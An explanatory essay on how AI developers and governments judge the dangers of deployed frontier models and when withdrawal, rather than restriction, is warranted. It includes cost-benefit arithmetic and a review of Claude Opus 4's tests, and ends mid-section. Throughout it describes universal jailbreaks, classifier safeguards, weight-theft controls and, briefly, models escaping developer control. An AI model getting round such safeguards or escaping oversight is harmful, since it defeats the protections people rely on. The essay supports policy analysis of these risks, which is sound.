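# Official risk findings on deployed frontier AI models and whether they support withdrawal

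## What a risk determination is and what can follow from it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers test new models for a few extreme dangers, chiefly help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale hacking and the automation of AI research, and publish their conclusions. A risk determination is such a conclusion, stated by a developer or a public body. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first company framework for making these determinations in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

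Some of these determinations sound alarming. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 to the public, and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, under protections that each company had reserved for models able to help people with modest training make weapons of mass casualty. If a maker says that a model already in public use may help someone build a weapon, should the maker take it out of service (withdrawal), or keep it running and limit its outputs, users or uses (restriction)? Anyone writing a rule that limits how large a model developers may train must also decide what to do about models already in service, because a cap on future training does not affect them.

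### From a test result to a decision

Developers reach a risk determination in four steps. They test what the model can do, compare the result with a threshold they wrote down beforehand, add safeguards, and judge the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes all four steps. In the example that follows, the developer of an invented model, Larch, uses OpenAI's procedure. The numbers are also invented.

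Larch refuses most questions about weapons, so a test of the ordinary product would mainly record refusals. The testers therefore use a variant that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software they have, since a determined attacker might get that far. They begin with automated tests. In biology, these cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include questions about fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Suppose Larch gets 71% of those questions right, above the 65% its developer had set in advance as a sign of trouble. The score is still only a proxy, because nobody has made anything. The developer can follow it with slower and more expensive work, such as probing by human experts or a study in a real laboratory. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people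 keep finding better ways to elicit its abilities. A finding made at release can therefore turn out to be too low a year later, even if the model hasn't changed.

The capability threshold is described in words, and a test score alone is not enough to determine whether a model meets it. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI's "High" level means that the model gives a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat. This help is judged by uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available means. The amount of uplift depends on the baseline, and OpenAI's is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. That baseline is sensible for judging how far AI has changed the danger, but poor for judging what withdrawing Larch would achieve. If three rival models help a novice just as much,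 Larch's uplift over 2021 may be large while its removal changes very little.

If the developer decides that Larch is High, it may still release the model once it has safeguards good enough for that level. Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing or stealing a capable model. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report series from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, groups the main ones into limits on the capability itself, training in how the model behaves, detection and intervention, and control over access. The best-known detection tool is the classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic (2026), on its page about the history of its safety policy, describes a design in which the classifier rescores an answer as the text appears. Heavier checks run afterwards, so they don't slow the user down.

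A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of dangerous requests, because making a weapon takes many answers and a single one seldom helps much. Anthropic therefore aimed the protections for Claude Opus 4 at long chains of help with a weapons project, and did not try to stop narrower jailbreaks or hide single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin.

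Theft is another risk. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without a classifier. Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls around the weights of Claude Opus 4. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, this gives the company time to notice a theft before it is complete.

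What remains after all this is residual risk, or in the words of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". Some made-up arithmetic for Larch may help here. Say that ten people a year seriously try to make a weapon with it. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success alone and a 5 in 1,000 chance with the model's full help, so the uplift is 4 in 1,000. Without safeguards that means

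10 × 0.004 = 0.04 extra attacks a year,

or one every 25 years. If the safeguards keep nine of the ten from getting the help, the figure falls to 0.004, or one every 250 years. Should an attack kill 10,000 people, the expected toll drops from 400 deaths a year to 40. Those 40 are also the most that withdrawing Larch could save, and it would save them only if the tenth person could not turn to another model.

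Nobody knows the real inputs well, least of all the number of serious attempts. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows that a finding about capability determines only one factor in the risk.

The decision is a judgement. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the company defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or different conditions of release. OpenAI's leadership then decides. The framework commits the group to recommending steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so the procedure favours restriction before anyone has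 looked at a particular model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and the company also undertakes to explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risks.

### Capability, doubt and danger

This process produces three different statements, which people often confuse in public discussion: "the model has the capability", "we cannot rule the capability out", and "the model as deployed is dangerous".

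On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its newest model, Astra, met the "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with no person guiding each step. Some weeks earlier, OpenAI had said only that Astra might reach this level, but more evidence and testing led it to conclude that the model does. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that the model had found two unknown flaws during testing and chained them together.

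In the two famous cases from 2025, the companies made weaker claims. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed the stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, and that it might remove them if later test results were favorable. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High as a precaution. Both statements describe the state of the evidence, and they follow from where the companies had placed the burden of proof. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, Anthropic could release a model with ordinary protections only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold.

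This kind of doubt will probably become more common, partly because existing tests are becoming less able to rule out dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out confidently that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. If withdrawal were automatic whenever a developer could not rule out a capability, many models that are harmless in practice would be withdrawn, and developers would have a strong incentive not to admit doubt.

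The danger a deployed model poses depends on residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place, which can be low even when the model has dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, credits Claude Opus 4.6 with high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge, notes that the model is in wide commercial use, and rates the risk of its helping to produce known kinds of weapon as "very low but not negligible". That rating takes into account the classifiers, the vetting of users and the security of the weights as well as the model's knowledge. A weaker model deployed without such protections could therefore be more dangerous than a stronger model that has them.

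The last of the three statements bears most directly on withdrawal, but it is also the hardest for an outsider to check, because it depends on safeguards that the developer built and largely tested itself.

### Who issues determinations, and in what documents

Most determinations come from developers, usually in a system card, which a company publishes with a new model and which mainly covers what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. Anthropic's risk reports are a newer form. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, covering every model it offers to the public, some that only its own staff use, and the safeguards around them. A reason to withdraw a model is more likely to appear in a risk report, because a system card describes the model at the time of release. Anthropic has proposed that the law require both documents, with a risk report at least every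 six months.

Anthropic distinguishes "marginal" risk, the danger its own systems add to what other developers' systems already pose, from "absolute" risk, the danger if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A model's marginal risk can be low simply because other developers' models are just as dangerous. Marginal risk is the relevant measure for a decision about one model, while a government considering a rule for the whole industry needs to know the absolute risk.

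Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test frontier models and issue their own findings. Outside reviewers also issue findings. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, received non-public material from Anthropic and assessed the part of the February report that rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was judging the report's argument, and a reviewer can reject the argument for a low rating without believing that the risk is high.

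Outside review is still largely at the company's discretion. Anthropic commits to a full review only when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk, or when the trust that helps govern the company requests one. OpenAI has begun a pilot in which METR and three other organisations examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, as described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

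### What can follow, from monitoring to shutdown

The mildest response is monitoring, in which all users keep full access while the company watches for misuse and closes the accounts behind it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some involving biological misuse. Monitoring suits projects that take an attacker weeks, but it is of little use when one conversation is enough to do the damage.

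Blocking topics goes a step further. Everyone keeps the model, but classifiers stop it from answering in certain areas. This hinders people who have legitimate reasons to ask. Fried reported that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards could wrongly flag legitimate work, and that for software connected directly to the model, a flag ends the task even when the task has nothing to do with security.

A developer can soften that by vetting users, so that a hospital laboratory or a security firm gets answers that the public does not. OpenAI chose this approach for Astra, planning a broad release but reserving the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework had prescribed a halt to further development at the Critical level, the top of its scale, until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Even a Critical finding therefore required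 better protection, not a permanent ban.

Holding back a model means deciding before release not to offer it to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model it called "Model 2", which was apparently stronger than its best released model. Holding a model back disrupts far less than withdrawing it, because no hospital or business depends on it yet. But staff may still use a held-back model and thieves may still want to steal it, which is why OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

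Withdrawal ends all access to a model already in service. It can be permanent or temporary, for instance while engineers repair a safeguard that a universal jailbreak has defeated. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing deployment to make its models safer, even where its policy does not require a pause. A government can also force a withdrawal, as happened in June 2026. After a withdrawal, the weights remain on the company's computers and need guarding unless the company deletes them.

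All of these responses, apart from holding back, assume that the developer runs the model on machines it controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or vetting. Users can also retrain it until it stops refusing, and no one can recall the copies. OpenAI therefore treats a release of weights as a change that can call for a new assessment, in which testers retrain the model as an attacker might. For such models, the last effective decision comes before release. Open-weight models also limit what withdrawing a closed model can achieve, because an attacker who loses access to the closed model may get the same help from an open-weight one that is already on thousands of computers.

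## When a finding would justify withdrawing a model

Withdrawing a model takes it away from all its users, most of whom were doing nothing dangerous with it. Restricting the model affects them less, so it is the better choice unless it leaves substantial danger that withdrawal would remove. That happens only when four conditions all hold.

A finding justifies withdrawal only if the model gives serious uplift. Even alarming scores on biology tests don't justify withdrawal if the model leaves a novice no closer to making a weapon.

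Withdrawal is justified only if the model's safeguards have failed or nobody can tell whether they work. Some failures are more serious than others. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many dangerous tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can get hold of it. A jailbreak that yields one low-risk answer calls for a patch. If a jailbreak works on the first try for many dangerous tasks and is already circulating online, it may be sensible to take the model down until engineers have a fix. Anthropic had an interest in the matter because US export controls had led it to take two models offline before it wrote the proposal, but its complaint that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" was reasonable.

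Withdrawing a model is justified only if attackers would struggle to get equivalent help elsewhere, because an attacker who loses one model will try the next. The harm averted must also outweigh what users lose, which is whatever advantage this model has over the next best one, plus the trouble of switching. A hospital that has built software around the model loses much more than someone who asks it for recipes.

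The strength of the case for withdrawal depends on the product of uplift, the leakiness of safeguards and scarcity. If any one of them is close to zero, the case is weak, however high the other two are.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that 20 people or groups a year make a serious attempt at a mass-casualty weapon, and that full, unguarded help from a certain model raises each one's chance of success by 1 percentage point. That gives

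20 × 0.01 = 0.2 extra successful attacks a year,

or one every five years. Now suppose that other models supply 80% of the same help. Attackers who lose this model keep most of their uplift, and only the remaining 20% depends on whether this model is available:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 attacks a year.

Any decision about this one model can prevent at most 0.04 attacks a year, or one every 25 years. If its safeguards let 10% of the dangerous help through, restricting the model prevents 0.036 attacks a year, and withdrawing it prevents a further 0.004, or one every 250 years. If the safeguards fail completely, restriction prevents none and withdrawal prevents the full 0.04.

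In general, the extra benefit of withdrawal is

attempts × uplift × share of the help unavailable elsewhere × share that gets past the safeguards.

The table changes the inputs one or two at a time.

| Case | Attacks averted a year by restriction | Further attacks averted a year by withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.036 | 0.004 |
| 100 attempts a year, or uplift of 5 percentage points | 0.18 | 0.02 |
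| Safeguards let half the help through | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Safeguards fail completely | 0 | 0.04 |
| No other model gives the help | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Other models give 99% of the help | 0.0018 | 0.0002 |
| Safeguards fail and no other model gives the help | 0 | 0.2 |

More attempts at misuse, or more uplift from the model, increase the value of withdrawal and restriction in the same proportion. They therefore strengthen the case for acting without favouring withdrawal over restriction. Only the share of attempts that get past the safeguards changes the benefit of one relative to the other.

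Doubt about the safeguards can matter more than the leak testers measured. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the leak is 10%, but sees a 10% chance that the safeguards don't work at all against a determined attacker. The expected leak is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 19%, and the extra benefit of withdrawal nearly doubles, to 0.0076 attacks prevented a year. More than half of that benefit comes from the possibility that the tests were wrong.

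To compare this with what users lose, we can put both in dollars. Suppose that 30 million people use the model, that each would lose $20 a year by moving to the next best one, and that society will pay $10 million to prevent a death. Withdrawal then costs $600 million a year, which is justified only if a successful attack would kill more than 15,000 people with working safeguards, or more than 1,500 with failed ones. For an attack that kills a million, withdrawal saves 4,000 expected lives a year even when the safeguards work as measured. Those lives are valued at $40 billion, far more than withdrawal costs. (Attacks on that scale are presumably harder to carry out, so an uplift of 1 percentage point is probably too high for them.) The size of the worst case can therefore determine whether withdrawal is justified, but it is one of the inputs that people know least about.

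Rival models can reduce both the harm that withdrawal would prevent and the benefit that users would lose. If attackers could use a rival for most of what they want to do, ordinary users probably could too. The two reductions may not be equal, though, because an attacker needs any adequate model for only a few months, while a business may have years of work tied to a particular one.

Withdrawal could also avert more attacks if several developers acted together. If the other 80% of the help came entirely from closed models with equally weak safeguards, withdrawing all of them would avert 0.02 attacks a year beyond what restriction achieves, five times the 0.004 that one developer could avert alone. If it came from open-weight models, withdrawing all the closed models would still avert only 0.004, so the calculation depends heavily on tests of how capable open-weight models are.

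Withdrawal has to be better than the best available restriction, even if that restriction is crude. A developer whose biology classifier has failed could block all biology questions for a month, or send them to a weaker model. That would annoy many researchers but be far less disruptive than a shutdown. Withdrawal is most useful when no crude restriction works, for instance because a universal jailbreak gets around every filter, or because the danger lies in what the model does by itself, which blocking a topic can't prevent. Withdrawal doesn't stop thieves who already hold a copy of the weights from using them.

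### The precautionary argument

The calculation above treats a catastrophe as a large loss that can be averaged with the others. Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) that this is a mistake when the harm could be ruinous, meaning that it spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone. An engineered pandemic is the obvious candidate. A society that keeps accepting a small chance of ruin will eventually be ruined, and will lose the benefits it gained by taking the risk. At 0.004 attacks a year, the chance of at least one in 25 years is almost 10%. Withdrawal is easy to reverse. If the fear turns out to be groundless, the company can restore the model, and users will have lost some months of service. It therefore seems reasonable to withdraw a model to avoid a permanent harm, even if the fear is probably groundless.

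The argument gets stronger because testing can't establish that only 10% of the risk leaks through. Testers can show that a jailbreak exists but not that none does, and the attacker who matters most is the one with a method no tester thought of. Anthropic writes that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. The quiet record since 2025 offers limited reassurance, since we would expect roughly the same record whether the safeguards were excellent or useless. If an unguarded model caused 0.2 extra attacks a year, there would still be a 55% chance of three years passing without one.

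Some researchers put the burden of proof on the developer. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that developers should have to demonstrate that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do, and that governments must be prepared to halt both development and deployment in response to worrying capabilities. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that systems which break basic rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons, must be recalled from the market, and that the difficulty of preventing such behaviour is no excuse. On this view, a finding that such a capability cannot be ruled out is reason enough to withdraw a model unless the developer can make a strong case for its safeguards. The argument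 for putting the burden on the developer is that it has the evidence and earns the profit, while the people who would die in a pandemic never agreed to the risk.

One reply comes from legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005), which argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every course of action, including precaution, because everything carries some risk. Withdrawing a model could delay a medicine or leave unfixed a software flaw that defenders would have found with its help. This is a serious objection to stopping AI as a whole, but a much weaker one to withdrawing a single model for a few months, since it is hard to name a ruinous harm that would follow.

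A more damaging reply to the precautionary argument is that withdrawal may leave the ruinous risk almost unchanged. In the example, withdrawing this model lowers attackers' extra successes only from 0.164 to 0.16 a year, because they can still use other models. Someone who finds 0.164 intolerable should find 0.16 intolerable as well. The precautionary argument therefore supports acting on all comparable models together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects a general halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives as reasons that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

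Supporters of precaution reply that every developer can point to its rivals and say that its own withdrawal would change little. If all developers accept that excuse, none will ever act. A government can prevent this for closed models within its reach, but not for copies that people have already downloaded. The disagreement is mostly about facts, namely how good the freely available models are and whether governments can coordinate.

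Developers can also argue that safeguards can be measured. Anthropic built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the bug bounties, or paid public contests, that it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reports that the system met its goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty hunters combined. This is useful progress, but the comparison doesn't give the leak rate against a patient, well-funded team, which the calculation needs.

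Assigning the burden of proof also requires deciding how much proof is enough. If the developer must prove that the risk is zero, no model passes, including many that are harmless. If a good argument is enough, someone has to judge it, and today the developer usually does. The precautionary argument supports withdrawal most strongly when a model is clearly ahead of its rivals in a field where the harm could spread, and outsiders have shown that its safeguards fail. If several equally capable models are on the market, the argument supports pressing for a rule that covers all of them.

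### What the companies have promised

Anthropic once had an explicit withdrawal clause. According to GovAI, its original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, set out the steps to follow if a model needed ASL-3 protections that the company could not provide at once. The company would first take interim measures, such as blocking answers or handing some subjects to a less capable model. If those could not reduce the risk adequately, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the capability threshold. The model could return when the protections were ready. If the problem was the security of the weights, the company would delete them.

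The trigger was a dangerous capability, or failure to rule one out, combined with safeguards that did not work. It did not take into account what users would lose, although Anthropic promised to choose, among adequate interim measures, those that changed the customer's experience least. Anthropic also expected to need the stronger steps only rarely. Under a footnote, it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and thereby posed a serious risk to the world, on the ground that Anthropic would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

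Even this clause depended on Anthropic's willingness to follow it. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, pointed out in May 2025 that the company judged its own compliance, could revise its commitments through a process it had designed, and faced no penalty for a breach beyond damage to its reputation.

Anthropic removed the clause in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), does not commit Anthropic to taking a deployed model out of service. Anthropic explains the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A critic in the online discussion *responsible scaling policy v3* called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy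 "massive", which is correct as far as withdrawal is concerned.

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay are conditional, and both concern models able to automate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise would apply to a model that helps novices make known biological weapons.

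The first of these promises came closer to applying in November 2026. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for automated research (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based this on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. To apply, the promise would still require clear evidence that no competitor was close, which Anthropic would probably struggle to produce while OpenAI and Google release models of similar strength.

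If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other developers' models are dangerous anyway, Version 3.4 requires it to say what it knows about those models and describe its efforts to secure regulation. Its board and the trust that helps govern it must both approve the risk report. The company remains free to withdraw a model whenever it likes. On 30 November 2026 it voluntarily took the milder step of pausing the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but left models already in service available.

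The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no withdrawal clause comparable to Anthropic's old one. Its Safety Advisory Group can propose different conditions of release, which could in principle include ending access, but the framework sets no point at which OpenAI must do so. The framework too has a provision about rivals. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it says so publicly, judges that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stays more protective than the other developer.

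The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework require the company's governance body to approve a safety case before the general release of any model that has reached a capability threshold. A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. After release, the company updates the safety case as new tests and threats appear, and may update the safeguards. If the available protections are inadequate, its plan "may involve" pausing deployment or further development. That could apply to a model already in service, but the wording does not commit the company to a pause.

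### What governments can order

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system that is in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. If withdrawing a model means ending all access to it, "recall" is the closer of the two terms.

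The article allows the Commission to request risk-reducing measures when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a Union-wide risk. It sets no such test for withdrawal or recall, which fall under the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". This leaves the Commission a good deal of discretion. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures. Although the article calls these measures requests, a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

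The procedure nonetheless gives providers several chances to avoid withdrawal. Before requesting any measure, the Commission's AI Office may open a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments to reduce the risk. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. The Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex (2024), adds the procedural rights of EU product law, including a right to be heard first except in urgent cases. These provisions suggest that the normal result would be restriction rather than withdrawal.

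Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did so in 2025. A signatory that finds the systemic risk from its model unacceptable, or likely to become so soon, must take measures before proceeding. The listed measures include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model "as necessary". The signatory itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote. Anthropic no longer promises in its own policy to withdraw models, but it remains bound by the code in Europe.

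The United States has no comparable law. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals with models before release and mainly with hacking. It directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models, and it has no provision for taking a deployed model offline. But it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and ten days later the government used one of them, export controls, against two Anthropic models. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'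 Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September is also voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The bill would explicitly allow the US government to block a model that imminently threatened to kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the power would cover a model's "release or use", so it would apply to models already in service. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department,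 whom the developers could pay, would have to report such a danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. A judge in Washington would decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

Fifty casualties is a low threshold compared with the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but "imminent" is a harder condition to meet. In the worst case in the table above, a model with failed safeguards and no rivals adds one successful attack every five years. That is a very serious risk, yet a company's lawyers could plausibly argue that no particular attack is imminent. The bill would suit an emergency in which someone is already using a jailbroken model to prepare an attack, but it would do little about a small, steady chance of disaster. It also puts the burden of proof on the government, the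 reverse of what Bengio, Hinton and Russell ask for.

Safety advocates criticized the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. That is plausible if the draft's narrow grounds replaced the broader powers the government used in June. Anthropic replied that the draft reflected proposals it had made openly since June, but it agreed to revise part of it after the criticism, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

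## How developers classified their models in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 the question of withdrawal hardly arose, because developers judged their models too weak to help an amateur build a weapon. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk. It rated GPT-4o low for biological threats because it found that the model gave people too little help in creating one to warrant a medium rating. Its next major model, o1, received a medium rating because in OpenAI's tests it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*, the company did not rate o1 higher because such experts already know a great deal and non-experts could not use the model to create a threat.

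*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a commentary from the time, cast doubt on the claim about non-experts. OpenAI's tests found that o1-preview, the early version of o1, was much more useful than Google for trained experts planning an attack, but this doesn't show whether it would also help a novice.

Under the rule on o1's scorecard, OpenAI could deploy only models with a "post-mitigation" score of medium or below, meaning the score after accounting for safeguards (OpenAI, 2024). Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI instead rates capability alone and assesses safeguards afterwards. A model rated High in 2025 might have been rated medium under the older rule, so part of the apparent increase in danger between the two years comes from the change in scale.

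Anthropic kept all its models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) until May 2025. At that level it trained models to refuse dangerous requests and defended the weights against opportunistic theft. The refusals could not have added much to the case that the models were safe. When the company wrote its policy, universal jailbreaks were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use", according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). If the models were safe, it was because a person who got past the refusals would find little of use.

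### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's threshold for stronger protections covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crossed it if it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in getting, making or using such a weapon. The company had in mind someone with an undergraduate science degree. It measured the help against the tools available in 2023, which made uplift harder to find than with OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

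Anthropic classified Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, as below the ASL-3 threshold. It tested six versions of the model from different points in training, and its testing team and an internal team of critics debated the results over several rounds. The model gave people some help on stand-in tasks for weapons work, but Anthropic concluded in its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* that it was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Anthropic also warned of a "substantial probability" that the next model would need ASL-3.

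After that launch, Anthropic decided to put the stronger protections on its next top model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice running them. The activation of ASL-3 is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it sounds, because Anthropic had decided on it in advance and partly for practice.

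Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, and its test results were mixed. The table shows them alongside the results for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released the same day and kept at ASL-2.

| Test | Result that would raise concern | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring a virus, first task (up to five attempts) | Above 80% points to ASL-3; below 50% rules it out | 83% | 55% |
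| Acquiring a virus, second task (up to five attempts) | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA that slips past the screening of gene synthesis companies | A working design that evades several screening methods | No | No |
| Four tests of laboratory skills | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Nearing human level |
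| Virology questions with images | Above the experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

Anthropic learned little from the virology questions, because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts on them. On the weapons questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor. The worrying evidence came from the long virus tasks and from specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte, who questioned the model for three days. They reported substantially increased risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, but also found that the model kept making critical errors, which would have stopped many attackers. The result of a small controlled trial with novices was just below the limit that Anthropic considered acceptable.

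Anthropic concluded that "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks for Claude Opus 4". It did not find that the model had definitely crossed the ASL-3 threshold, and it left open returning the model to ASL-2. It ruled out ASL-4, the next level up, which covers substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

Anthropic said it had ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. Yet the model scored between 50% and 80% on both virus tasks, a range where the company's own scheme calls for more evaluation. Anthropic relied on the model's weaker results elsewhere, including an assessment by Deloitte's experts, who found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. That reading is defensible, but it shows how much judgement went into classifying two sibling models differently.

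Epoch AI, an outside research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed eight developers' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and found no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. The tests are mostly written, so they can't measure manual skills that people learn only in the lab, and they barely address the difficulty of secretly obtaining a well-equipped laboratory. Many are also described in too little detail for outsiders to check the results, and the companies have an incentive to find less danger than there is. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the test results make the danger plausible and cannot rule it out.

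Both halves of that verdict seem right. Doubt of this kind is a good reason to add safeguards that barely affect most users, but a weak reason to withdraw the model from everyone, since nobody had shown that it gave serious uplift.

### What the ASL-3 protections cover

Anthropic had in mind an attacker who has little training and needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. A universal jailbreak helps such a person only if the model's answers remain detailed and correct.

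The main defence is a set of classifiers. Anthropic sorted uses of the model into three groups (forbidden, possibly legitimate but relevant to weapons, and clearly harmless), generated artificial conversations for each, and trained the classifiers to tell the groups apart. It also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, hires firms to watch black markets for such jailbreaks, and exempts some customers with legitimate needs after checking them by hand.

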